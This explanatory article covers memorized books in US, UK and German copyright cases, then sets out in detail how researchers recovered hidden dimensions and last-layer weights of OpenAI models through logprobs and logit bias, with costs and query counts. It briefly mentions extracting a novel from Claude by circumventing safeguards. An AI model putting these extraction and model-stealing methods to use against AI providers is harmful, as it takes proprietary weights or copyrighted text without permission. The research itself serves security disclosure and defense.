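### Memorized books in court

Cooper wrote the critique because people suing or thinking of suing AI companies had asked about citing the paper. In the United States, the main question in these cases is whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors, including how much of the work the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. A model that reproduces books could weaken the company's defense on both of these factors. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from".

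Two federal courts in California ruled in June 2025 on whether training language models on books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training Claude on books was fair use but did not extend that ruling to the company's pirated copies, and the parties later settled. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use. According to Cooper, he also noted that evidence of harm to the market for books could have counted against Meta, but that the plaintiffs had not provided it.

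Both judges noted that the plaintiffs had no convincing evidence that the models could output copies of their books, so neither court had to decide what such evidence would mean. Ahmed and colleagues ran their experiments two months later, and their results would not automatically have helped these plaintiffs. Llama 3.1, for example, had memorized almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, by the plaintiff Richard Kadrey. An author who wants to rely on extraction needs evidence that the defendant's model memorized their own book, so evidence that Claude memorized Harry Potter would not show that Meta's model memorized *Sandman Slim*.

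Liu and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, argue that weak safeguards should count against a fair use defense. They draw on the Google Books litigation, in which the court accepted Google's scanning of whole books partly because the company kept the scans secure and showed users only snippets. They reason that the comparison with Google Books weakens if users can get the full text out of a language model. The Copyright Office took a similar view in a May 2025 report, writing that effective limits on a model's output can favor the developer.

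Some of the extraction experiments support this argument better than others. The runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 are the most useful to a plaintiff, because they produced most of a novel in order, for a few dollars, without fine-tuning or circumventing safeguards. Extracting a nearly complete copy from Claude cost about $120 and required circumventing safeguards, which a court might treat as abuse by the user. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate a book.

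The coverage results from fine-tuned models are the least useful. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book. The outputs were scattered fragments mixed with other text, which nobody would buy in place of a novel. The researchers also needed the book both to write the summaries and to find the fragments. But the long runs of text from the book could still matter to a court deciding whether the model contains a copy of it, because that doesn't depend on whether anyone would use the output as a substitute.

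European courts have reached different answers to that question. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London ruled in November 2025 that an image generator did not infringe copyright in the UK, because it did not store the pictures it had trained on. Liu and colleagues suggest that the court might have decided otherwise if it had seen evidence of stored copies. They also point out that a developer who trains a model in a country whose law allows it could still be liable wherever it distributes the model, if the model itself contains copies.

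A German court accepted much of that reasoning in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which manages music rights, sued over text that ChatGPT produced in response to simple prompts. The court found that both the output and the memorized text inside the model could be infringing copies. An OpenAI executive announced in December 2025 that the company would appeal, and the appeal was still pending when Ahmed and colleagues published their study in January 2026.

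## Why a model's outputs reveal the size and weights of its last layer

Extracting a novel from a model shows that the weights contain it, but doesn't reveal the value of any weight. Carlini and colleagues recovered weights, though only from the last layer, without needing memorized text or unusual prompts. Their method relies on the multiplication that turns a model's final internal vector into logits. They first assumed an API that returns every token's logit, and later worked out how to reconstruct the logits that real APIs don't return.

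### Why the logits follow a pattern

The last layer multiplies the final internal vector, here called h, by the embedding projection matrix W to get the logits z:

z = W · h

The hidden vector h and each row of the weight matrix W have d entries, where d is the hidden dimension. The smallest LLaMA model computes 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers. Users of the hypothetical API see the logits z, but not W or h.

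Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of two. The table shows its logits for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Logit when h = (2, 1) | Logit when h = (1, 3) | Logit when h = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The third output equals −0.2 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. For token D, for example, −0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −1. The same coefficients work for every token because the hidden vector (0, 1) is −0.2 times (2, 1) plus 0.4 times (1, 3), and multiplying by W preserves this relationship.

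Any vector with two entries is a combination of (2, 1) and (1, 3), so every output of this model is a combination of the first two outputs. No prompt could produce the logits (1, 0, 0, 0), for instance, because C's logit is always the sum of A's and B's. An outsider could collect outputs until every new one was a combination of the earlier ones. This would happen after two outputs, which matches the model's hidden dimension of two.

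The possible outputs form a plane through zero, called a subspace, inside a four-dimensional space. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) described much the same attack at about the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They note that researchers had written about this limit on outputs as early as 2018, under the name "softmax bottleneck".

The outsider doesn't need the logits of the whole vocabulary. Almost any set of more than d tokens is enough, so three tokens would be enough for the tiny model. Logprobs work as well as logits, even though they leave one shared constant unknown. Subtracting the average logprob from each logprob removes the constant, and the results still lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions.

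### The first lemma

Let Q be a matrix with the outputs for n prompts as its columns, and let H be a matrix with the corresponding hidden vectors as its columns. Then Q = W · H. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Lemma 4.1 of the paper says:

rank(Q) ≤ d, and rank(Q) = d if W and H both have rank d

The first part always holds, because every column of Q is a combination of the d columns of W. The second part needs prompts that are varied enough. If every prompt to the tiny model produced a hidden vector that was a multiple of (2, 1), an outsider would count one dimension instead of two. Carlini and colleagues consider such an undercount very unlikely with enough random prompts, since the hidden vectors would all have to lie in a space of fewer than d dimensions.

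### Singular values and the sudden drop

Counting independent columns works only with exact numbers, but computers round their results. If the API returned 0.01 instead of 0 as A's logit in the third output, that output would no longer be an exact combination of the other two, and the count would give a hidden dimension of three. With real models, rounding makes almost every output look independent.

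A calculation called singular value decomposition gets around this by measuring how far the outputs extend in different directions. It finds the direction in which they extend furthest overall, then the one at right angles to it in which they extend furthest, and so on. Each direction's singular value is the square root of the sum of the outputs' squared lengths along it. The three outputs in the table have singular values of 6.44, 2.55 and 0, and the last is 0 because the outputs all lie in the plane.

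With the rounding error, the singular values become 6.44, 2.55 and 0.0075. The third is no longer zero, but it is about 340 times smaller than the second, while the second is only 2.5 times smaller than the first. The drop after the second value shows that the hidden dimension is 2.

The attack on the hidden dimension has three steps:

1. Send n random prompts, where n is larger than the hidden dimension is likely to be, and record the logits.
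2. Calculate the singular values of the outputs and sort them from largest to smallest.
3. Find the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. The number of values before that drop is the estimated hidden dimension.

An outsider can tell whether n, the number of prompts, is large enough by checking for a drop in the singular values. When Carlini and colleagues sent the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model fewer than 2,048 prompts, every prompt added another large singular value, so there was no drop. Each prompt beyond 2,048 added only a tiny one.

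Small errors in the logits do little to hide the drop in singular values. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, added random noise to the logits of an artificial model with a hidden dimension of 64. With noise of 0.0001, the 64th singular value was about 25,000 times the 65th. With noise of 1, about as large as the logits themselves, it was only 2.6 times the 65th, but this was still enough to identify the hidden dimension correctly. The error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise, so the size is much easier to recover than the weights.

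Companies often store weights as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers to save memory. Carlini and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model at 16, 8 and 4 bits and recovered the same hidden dimension d with the same number of queries each time. This makes sense because a matrix of rounded weights still has only d columns.

### Recovering the weights

The same outputs also contain the last layer's weights, multiplied by an unknown matrix. Placing the tiny model's first two outputs side by side gives a matrix with the rows (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (1, −2). This matrix is W · G, where G is a 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden vectors, which the outsider doesn't know.

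Carlini and colleagues use many more outputs than the minimum, which makes the result more precise. Singular value decomposition splits Q into three matrices:

Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ

The columns of U are the directions it found, Σ contains the singular values, and V records how much of each direction each output contains (Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped). Only the first d directions matter. The first part of Lemma 4.2 says that

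U · Σ = W · G, for some d × d matrix G

The columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1, so multiplying both sides of the decomposition by V gives Q · V = U · Σ. Substituting Q = W · H gives U · Σ = W · (H · V), so G = H · V.

### Why W itself stays hidden

The second part of the lemma says that nobody can recover W exactly from the outputs of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. If G⁻¹ is the matrix that reverses G, then

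(W · G) · (G⁻¹ · h) = W · h

A model with W · G as its last layer and G⁻¹ · h as its hidden vector would therefore give the same logits as the original. The table shows this for the tiny model's third prompt, where G⁻¹ · h is (−0.2, 0.4). These are the same two numbers used earlier to combine the first two outputs into the third, which is −0.2 times the first plus 0.4 times the second.

| Token | Row of W | Logit when h = (0, 1) | Row of W · G | Logit when h = (−0.2, 0.4) |
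|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 3) | 1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | (3, 4) | 1 |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | (1, −2) | −1 |

This is what "up to symmetries" means in descriptions of the attack. Multiplying W by G preserves some facts about W, such as C's row being the sum of A's and B's, but it doesn't preserve lengths and angles. For example, A's and B's rows are at right angles in W but not in W · G. Somebody who knew the hidden vectors could recover W from W · G. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues used a similar method in 2021 on models whose lower layers were public.

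Changing the last layer's weights can leave the outputs the same only if the rest of the network can produce the altered hidden vectors to match. Each layer of a transformer reads from a running vector and adds its result to it, so changing the weights with which every layer reads and writes can alter the running vector without affecting what any layer computes. But most transformers also have a normalization step, which rescales the vector to a fixed length just before the last layer. Stretching the vector would interfere with this step, so Carlini and colleagues proved the second part of the lemma using only rotations and reflections, which would not.

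In principle, an outsider can recover W up to a rotation or reflection. The rescaled hidden vectors all lie on a sphere, and W stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid. Fitting an ellipsoid to the outputs shows how W stretches each direction, so only the sphere's original orientation remains unknown. But this takes about 2.1 million complete outputs for a hidden dimension of 2,048, and in the worst case doubling the dimension makes the calculation take 64 times as long. The researchers demonstrated the method on a Pythia model with 14 million weights and called it prohibitive for large production models.

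They normally recovered W up to an unknown G instead. For the smallest LLaMA model, G contains about 16.8 million unknown numbers, while W contains 131 million. Recovery up to a rotation would halve the number of unknowns in G.

Rounded weights might make it possible to remove the ambiguity altogether. If a company stores W as 4-bit numbers, for example, almost any wrong choice of G would give a matrix with entries that aren't among the permitted values. Finding the right G is extremely hard in general, but Carlini and colleagues point out that it may not be hard in every case.

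### Tests on six open models

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six models with public weights, so they could check the results. They used the true W to find the G that gave the closest match between W and the recovered matrix, then measured the typical remaining error per weight.

| Model | True hidden dimension | Recovered dimension | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 |
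| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion weights | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion weights | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 |

A randomly initialized matrix had an error of about 0.02. The researchers describe this as 100 to 500 times the error of their recovered weights, but their figures give roughly 30 to 50 times for the GPT-2 models and 250 to 670 times for the others. Using the true weights to choose G doesn't explain the small errors. For the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, each column of W gives 32,000 equations with 4,096 unknowns, so an unrelated matrix would still fit badly.

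Finlayson and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia models with hidden dimensions from 512 to 1,024. For every model, the singular values dropped exactly at the index equal to the model's hidden dimension.

The result of 2,047 for the smaller Pythia model is one too low. In the post announcing their paper, Carlini and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's normalization, LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the hidden vector's entries from each entry. The entries then add up to zero, so the last one depends on the others and the vectors have one dimension fewer. But according to the paper's appendix, models with LayerNorm usually add a fixed vector afterwards, which restores the dimension. For example, (1, −1) and (2, −2) are multiples of each other, but adding (0, 1) to each gives (1, 0) and (2, −1), which are not. The larger Pythia model also uses LayerNorm, and its result was exactly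 right. The smaller model's error is within the stated margin, so it may not need a special explanation.

An outsider can detect whether a model uses LayerNorm. Subtracting the average output from every output cancels the fixed vector, so the count should fall by one for a model with LayerNorm. It should stay the same for a model with RMSNorm, a version that doesn't subtract the mean of its input. This test gave the right answer for GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, for LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm, and for Gopher, a DeepMind model that combines RMSNorm with fixed vectors.

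### Why GPT-2 Small seemed to have 757 dimensions

The estimated size for GPT-2 Small was 11 too low, far outside the margin of error. Carlini and colleagues examined the model's final internal vectors directly for 10,000 prompts and found that they spanned only 757 dimensions at the default precision. With 64-bit numbers, the vectors spanned all 768, but the last dozen or so dimensions had much smaller singular values than the rest.

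Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found the same thing in W itself, where the singular values fall almost to zero after about the 755th. Changing the hidden vector along one of the remaining directions barely affects the logits. They also found that certain neurons in the layer before W write almost entirely to these directions. Their output makes the hidden vector longer, so normalization shrinks everything else in it to restore the fixed length. This brings the logits closer together and makes the model less confident, but hardly changes which token it ranks first.

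To test this, they set each neuron to its average value and measured the effect on the loss, once with the normalization scale free to change and once with it held fixed. For six of these neurons, holding the scale fixed removed a substantial part of the effect. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding it fixed made no significant difference.

The attack therefore measures how many dimensions visibly affect the outputs, which can be fewer than the developer built into the model. Dimensions with small singular values can still matter. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested this in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models by replacing the part of the hidden vector along the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values in W. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on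 average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

These directions carry much of the difference between the model's leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". A small change can reverse the order of two leading candidates even if it hardly affects the other tokens. Xu did not test GPT-2, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the errors in the table of six models, which are averages over the whole vocabulary. A recovered matrix could have a small average error and still rank the top tokens differently.

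### Why the method stops at one layer

The attack depends on the last layer being linear, which means that adding or scaling its inputs adds or scales its outputs in the same way. The layers below it are not linear. Many neural networks, for example, use a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns 1 and −1 into 1 and 0, which add up to 1, but it turns their sum, 0, into 0. An outsider therefore can't predict such a layer's new outputs by combining old ones. Carlini and colleagues write that they see "no obvious methodology" for extending the attack beyond the last layer.

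Khilar applied the method to an artificial model that passed 8 independent numbers through 32 nonlinear neurons. The singular values suggested 40 dimensions because the nonlinear layer had bent the set of possible vectors. Similarly, a circle is one-dimensional but doesn't fit inside a straight line. A second method, which used only small neighborhoods of the outputs, gave the right answer of 7 or 8 but did not recover the layer's weights.

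According to Khilar, the obstacle is that the outputs don't determine the weights that feed the neurons. In the artificial model, 1,792 of these 2,048 weights could change without altering any output. This is mostly because the inputs used only 8 of the 64 available dimensions, so weights that respond only to the other 56 had no effect. Real models may use far more of their dimensions, and Khilar leaves open whether their outputs determine these weights.

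An outsider can sometimes recover a model's weights despite nonlinearity. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved that this is possible for all the weights of a simplified model with a single attention head, one of the units that carry out attention. A query containing only one vector bypasses the nonlinear part and reveals some of the weights directly. With two vectors, the nonlinear part becomes a simple function that the outsider can invert, so each query gives one linear equation in the remaining weights. For vectors with d entries, d² + d queries are enough.

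The proof assumes that the outsider can send the model any list of numbers, but a production model accepts only tokens. Earlier attacks that recovered whole networks also depended on arbitrary numerical inputs and worked only on small networks. Production models also use several attention heads in each layer, and Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that different weights in such models can produce the same outputs for every input.

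## Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's models through the public API

To recover a model's last layer, an outsider needs the logits of the whole vocabulary for thousands of prompts, and no production API returned them. Carlini and colleagues had the idea for the attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial models' APIs. The attack worked because OpenAI's API returned the logprobs of the five most likely next tokens and let customers apply a logit bias to as many as 300 tokens per query. By combining these ordinary features, customers could work out the logit of any token, up to the shared constant.

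### How a bias brings a hidden logit into view

For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, OpenAI's API returns the logprobs of only the five most likely tokens, which reveals almost nothing about the other 49,995. Adding a large bias to one of those tokens pushes it into the top five, so its logprob appears in the reply. For the prompts Carlini and colleagues used, a bias of 100, the largest OpenAI accepts, was enough to lift any token to the top in most models.

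The customer can't recover the original logprob by subtracting the bias from the new one, because the bias also changes the amount that softmax subtracts from every logit. Suppose three tokens have logits of 5, 2 and 0. Without a bias, softmax subtracts 5.055, so the second token's logprob is −3.055. With a bias of 10 on the second token, softmax subtracts 12.001, so the logprob becomes −0.001. Subtracting the bias from that gives −10.001 instead of −3.055.

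The researchers got around this with a reference token R, the token that the model ranks first without any bias. R and the biased token appear in the same reply, so softmax has subtracted the same quantity from both, and it cancels when the customer compares them. If y_R and yᵢ are the logprobs of R and token i after the customer adds a bias B to i, and z_R and zᵢ are their original logits, then

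z_R − zᵢ = y_R − yᵢ + B

In the example, y_R is −7.001 and yᵢ is −0.001. The difference is −7, and adding 10 gives 3, which equals 5 − 2. Carlini and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign before B, which would give −17, so the minus must be an error. Finlayson and colleagues independently derived the same relation with the correct sign.

One query can compare several tokens with R. The table shows the result in the example when the customer adds 10 to both lower tokens at once and the API returns three logprobs.

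| Token | Original logit | Logit with bias | Logprob returned | Recovered gap from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 5 | 5 | −7.13 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 12 | −0.13 | −7.13 + 0.13 + 10 = 3 |
| Third | 0 | 10 | −2.13 | −7.13 + 2.13 + 10 = 5 |

OpenAI's API returned five logprobs in each reply, so each query revealed four logits relative to the reference token R. The customer repeated this with the next four tokens until they had covered the vocabulary. The API let customers bias up to 300 tokens per query, far more than this method needed, so the number of logprobs per reply limited the speed of the extraction.

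An attacker can recover five logits per query by dropping the reference token, but the results are worse. This method has to infer everything about the unbiased tokens from the probability that the biased ones leave over. In the example, this is only 0.08 percent, and with a bias of 100 it would be lost to rounding. Carlini and colleagues had to repeat so many queries that the five-logit method needed more than twice as many as the four-logit one. Finlayson and colleagues ran into the same instability and went back to a reference token.

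Other researchers had used logit bias in much the same way. According to Finlayson and colleagues, Morris and colleagues published a method in 2023 that reconstructed a model's outputs with one query per token, and used those outputs to guess hidden prompts. The new step was to apply the linear algebra of the last layer to logits reconstructed this way.

### The arithmetic for ada and babbage

Recovering the layer takes at least as many prompts as the hidden dimension. For ada, one of the smallest models OpenAI sold, that means 1,024 prompts, each with about 50,000 logits. The table gives the cost of recovering the whole layer for ada and for the next model up, babbage. The prices come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, which lists models the company has retired or plans to retire. The calculation assumes two tokens per query, one for the prompt and one for the reply.

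| | ada | babbage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Logits | 51.2 million | 102.4 million |
| Queries, at four logits each | 12.8 million | 25.6 million |
| Published upper limit on queries | 20 million | 40 million |
| Price per million tokens | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| Calculated cost | $10.24 | $25.60 |
| Published cost | $4 | $12 |

The number of queries fits the published limits, but the calculated costs are more than twice the published ones. Most of the difference probably comes from a refinement that let Carlini and colleagues get more logits from each prompt. They biased one token so strongly that the model kept repeating it, and gave four other tokens a slightly smaller bias to keep them in the top five. Each repeat served as a new, slightly longer prompt, for which the API returned logprobs. A ten-token reply uses 11 tokens including the prompt and reveals 40 logits, which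 would take 20 tokens with the simple method.

With very long replies, the number of tokens needed approaches one for every four logits, half what the simple method needs. That would lower the calculated costs to $5.12 and $12.80. The published costs are slightly lower, but close enough to be believable.

Finding only the hidden dimension takes far fewer queries, because the customer needs the logits of just over 1,024 tokens per prompt instead of all 50,000. In principle, that is about 260,000 queries for ada. The researchers report fewer than 2 million queries and a cost of $1, which would pay for 2.5 million tokens at ada's price. They evidently collected more than the minimum, which an outsider has to do to see the drop in the singular values.

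### What the attack recovered from five models

Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five OpenAI models, the only production models for which they had advance permission. The table gives their results.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Last layer | Cost of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | recovered, typical error 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | recovered, typical error 0.0007 | $12 |
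| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | found but not published | $200 | not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | found but not published | $800 | not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right. The confirmation matters because an outsider cannot check the result of an attack on a secret model, and the method had not always been exact on open models.

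The errors for ada and babbage, measured as for the open models, are close to those for the two GPT-2 models and roughly ten times those for Pythia and LLaMA. The researchers had worked directly with complete logits on GPT-2, so rebuilding the logits through OpenAI's API seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly.

The researchers also reused the data from ada and babbage to test for LayerNorm, and both models showed the loss of one dimension that indicates it. They expected this because OpenAI had based GPT-3's design almost entirely on GPT-2's. They could not test the GPT-3.5 models because they had already deleted the data from those models.

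Carlini and colleagues recovered last-layer weights from two small models and only the sizes of three others. They write in the paper's text that both attacks, on the size and on the whole layer, worked for all five models, but according to the notes to their results table, they did not run the layer attack on the last three, to protect the weights.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* gives the sizes of ada, babbage and babbage-002, on the grounds that disclosure would do no harm because OpenAI had deprecated all three. OpenAI had already shut down ada and babbage on 4 January 2024, two months before the paper came out, but babbage-002 was their replacement and was still in service. OpenAI announced its retirement only in September 2025 and set the shutdown for 28 September 2026, the same date as for the two GPT-3.5 models.

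One entry for babbage-002 also looks like a misprint. The table of results gives an upper limit of 4 million queries for recovering its whole layer, which is the same as the limit for recovering only the layer's size and a tenth of the limit for babbage. OpenAI's product page for the model, *babbage-002*, lists a price of $0.40 per million tokens, so the estimated $12 would pay for 30 million tokens. The intended limit was probably 40 million queries.

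### Why the GPT-3.5 models cost more

Finding the size of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct cost about 200 times as much as finding ada's, and finding the size of the GPT-3.5 chat model cost four times as much as that. The published upper bound on queries is 40 million for both GPT-3.5 models, so the difference in cost must come from the price per query.

The published costs of $200 and $800 probably differ because of token overhead. Carlini and colleagues found that gpt-3.5-turbo added seven tokens to every query, presumably the markers of its chat template, so a query with a one-token prompt and a one-token reply used nine tokens instead of two. OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens for replies from a GPT-3.5 chat model of 2023. At that price, 40 million queries would cost $160 at two tokens each and $720 at nine. These figures are rough, because the true number of queries was below 40 million and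 prompt tokens usually cost less than reply tokens, but they are close to the published ones.

Recovering the whole layer would cost an estimated ten times as much as finding its size, since the attack would have to cover a much larger vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The paper's summary gives under $2,000 for the layer and its introduction gives under $200 for the size, but both figures are for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. For the model behind ChatGPT, the estimates are $8,000 for the layer and $800 for the size.

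### An independent estimate for GPT-3.5

Finlayson and colleagues attacked a later version of the GPT-3.5 chat model between 1 and 19 February 2024, before OpenAI changed its API. They published their findings without confirmation from the company.

The researchers first had to deal with an API that didn't always give the same answer to the same query. They suspected that OpenAI was running several copies of the model on different hardware, which gave slightly different results. If the first four logits came from one copy and the next four from another, the reconstructed output would match neither.

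To tell which copy of the model had answered, Finlayson and colleagues left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query. The gap between those two logprobs doesn't depend on the biases, but it differs slightly from copy to copy, so it identifies the copy. Each query then yields three logits instead of four, and the customer has to keep querying until one copy has covered the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and four copies, they estimate 133,000 queries per complete output, compared with 25,000 for an API that always gives the same answer.

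The researchers collected nearly 6,000 outputs, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They still guessed that the hidden dimension was 4,096, reasoning that developers usually choose powers of two and that faulty outputs can only raise the apparent dimension. If 504 outputs had been corrupt, a model with 4,096 dimensions would seem to have 4,600.

OpenAI doesn't always choose a power of two for this dimension. Its babbage-002 has 1,536 dimensions and its GPT-2 XL has 1,600. Finlayson and colleagues' measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650, and 4,096 is a guess based on custom. Carlini and colleagues have an exact figure for an earlier version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has confirmed, but it isn't public, so no published figure for GPT-3.5 is both exact and confirmed.

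Finlayson and colleagues also found a shortcut for customers who want many complete outputs. Once they have as many independent outputs as the model has dimensions, they can calculate all of a new prompt's logits from about that many of them. In the tiny model with four tokens and two dimensions, suppose a new prompt gives A a logit of 0 and B a logit of 1. The only combination of the first two outputs that fits is −0.2 times the first plus 0.4 times the second, so C's logit must be 1 and D's must be −1. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, this reduces the queries needed for each further complete output from 25,000 to about 800. It doesn't reduce the queries needed to recover the last layer, because that attack consists of collecting the first 4,096 outputs.

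### Logit bias without logprobs

A company might stop returning logprobs to defend against this attack. Carlini and colleagues tested how much that would help by trying several methods on logits they already knew. The table shows the precision in bits, where each additional bit halves the error.

| What the API returns | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs, one used as the reference | 0.25 | 23.0 |
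| Top five logprobs, no reference | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| Only the top logprob, with biases limited to 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| No logprobs (best of three methods) | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Twenty-three bits correspond to an error of about one part in 8 million, and 18 bits to one part in 260,000. So logit bias was enough to recover logits quite precisely even when the API returned only the chosen token, though it took about 15 times as many queries as the best method with logprobs. The API in the third row, which the researchers considered more restricted than any a company would really offer, gave poorer results but still leaked information.

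At 3.7 queries per logit, ada's last layer would take about 190 million queries, or roughly $150 at two tokens each. The researchers estimate that the attack is about ten times cheaper with both features, which implies a cost of around $80,000 for the GPT-3.5 chat model without logprobs. They also calculated that no method of this kind could use fewer than about half as many queries, assuming for simplicity that a model's logits are spread evenly over their range.

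The researchers did not try these methods on production models, because of the expense. The methods have recovered logits under controlled conditions, but nobody has shown that they would work against a live API that gives inconsistent answers and limits the rate of queries.

### What the researchers showed for PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Carlini and colleagues report no size, weights or costs for Google's PaLM-2 or for GPT-4. They describe the attack as "applicable" to both because of what the two APIs offered at the time. The paper's summary nevertheless names PaLM-2 beside ChatGPT as an example of the models the attack works on, and the post announcing the paper says it was possible to steal part of either model.

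It was fairly safe to infer that Google's and OpenAI's leading models were vulnerable. The attack needs an API that reveals enough about the logits, and a model whose last layer is linear and narrower than its vocabulary. Before the paper appeared, both companies let customers of these models combine logprobs with logit bias. The design of the last layer was less certain because both companies kept their architectures secret, but most modern language models end in such a layer, and all five OpenAI models in the test did. Google also changed its API after the researchers reported the problem, which it would have had little reason to do if PaLM-2 had been immune.

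The attack would have cost much more on GPT-4. OpenAI charged $30 per million prompt tokens and $60 per million reply tokens for an early version of GPT-4, compared with $1.50 and $2 for a 2023 GPT-3.5 chat model. At 20 times the price, finding the size of a model as wide as GPT-3.5 would have cost at least $16,000, and recovering its last layer at least $160,000. If GPT-4 was wider, the cost of recovering the layer would have grown in proportion to the width, and the cost of finding the size in proportion to the width squared. The attack was probably possible on GPT-4, but it became famous for costing a few dollars on models that were several years old.

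Outsiders have since used GPT-4's logprobs to identify the number format of its logits, though not the model's width. Zhang, Rando and colleagues describe the method, which needs only one query, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. It searches for an amount that, when added to all 20 logprobs, gives numbers that a given format can store. If a format could store only whole numbers, for example, logprobs of −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 would fit it, because adding 0.41 gives 0, −1 and −2.

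By this test, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit numbers, while OpenAI's newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used 16-bit numbers. The lower precision probably does little to hide a model's size, since Carlini and colleagues found the same hidden dimension in a LLaMA model whether it ran at 16, 8 or 4 bits.

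## What the recovered facts are worth, and how they differ from copying a model's behaviour

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Carlini and colleagues, describes recovering the last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models. The number of weights in that layer is the vocabulary size multiplied by the hidden dimension. OpenAI has not confirmed how many weights ada and babbage had in total, so the table gives the last-layer count for five public models of known size. The Pythia and Llama 3 vocabulary sizes come from *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025).

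| Model | Vocabulary | Hidden dimension | Weights in last layer | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 50,304 | 512 | 26 million | 37% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 50,304 | 2,048 | 103 million | 7% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 32,000 | 4,096 | 131 million | 1.9% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 32,000 | 8,192 | 262 million | 0.4% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 128,256 | 8,192 | 1,051 million | 1.5% |

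The last layer's share of a model's weights usually shrinks as models grow. Doubling the hidden dimension doubles the last layer but roughly quadruples each layer below it, and larger models tend to have more layers. Llama 3 is an exception because its vocabulary is four times as large as LLaMA's. ada's hidden dimension of 1,024 falls between those of the two Pythia models, so its last layer may have held between 7 and 37 percent of its weights. For a model with tens of billions of weights, the same attack would recover less than 2 percent. These figures slightly overstate what the attack recovers, because it leaves the matrix G unknown. For the largest LLaMA, G has 67 million entries, about a quarter as many as the last layer.

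An outsider can do little with this layer alone. It turns the final internal vector into scores, but the other layers compute that vector, so someone with only the last layer still has to pay OpenAI for every reply. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" in learning it. They valued the result as the first precise information anyone had taken from a deployed transformer, and as proof that an outsider could take any weights at all. They suggested that the layer might make other attacks easier, or that changes in it might reveal how a company's fine-tuning service works, but they left both ideas to later researchers.

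*Logit Leakage Model Clone*, an entry in the security company Promptfoo's database, describes a later proposal for copying a model that starts by recovering the layer. The attacker needs fewer than 10,000 queries for this step, but only if the API returns unrounded logits, which none of the production APIs in the 2024 study did.

A competitor may learn more from the hidden dimension than from the weights, because the dimension tends to rise with a model's total size. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues guessed that GPT-3.5's hidden dimension was 4,096. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion weights, so they thought GPT-3.5 probably used a similar number for each token. This would have interested a competitor, because it would mean a fairly small model could perform as well as GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5's total number of weights could be much higher if it was a mixture of experts, which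 has several sets of weights and uses only some of them for each token.

### A way for customers to check what they are buying

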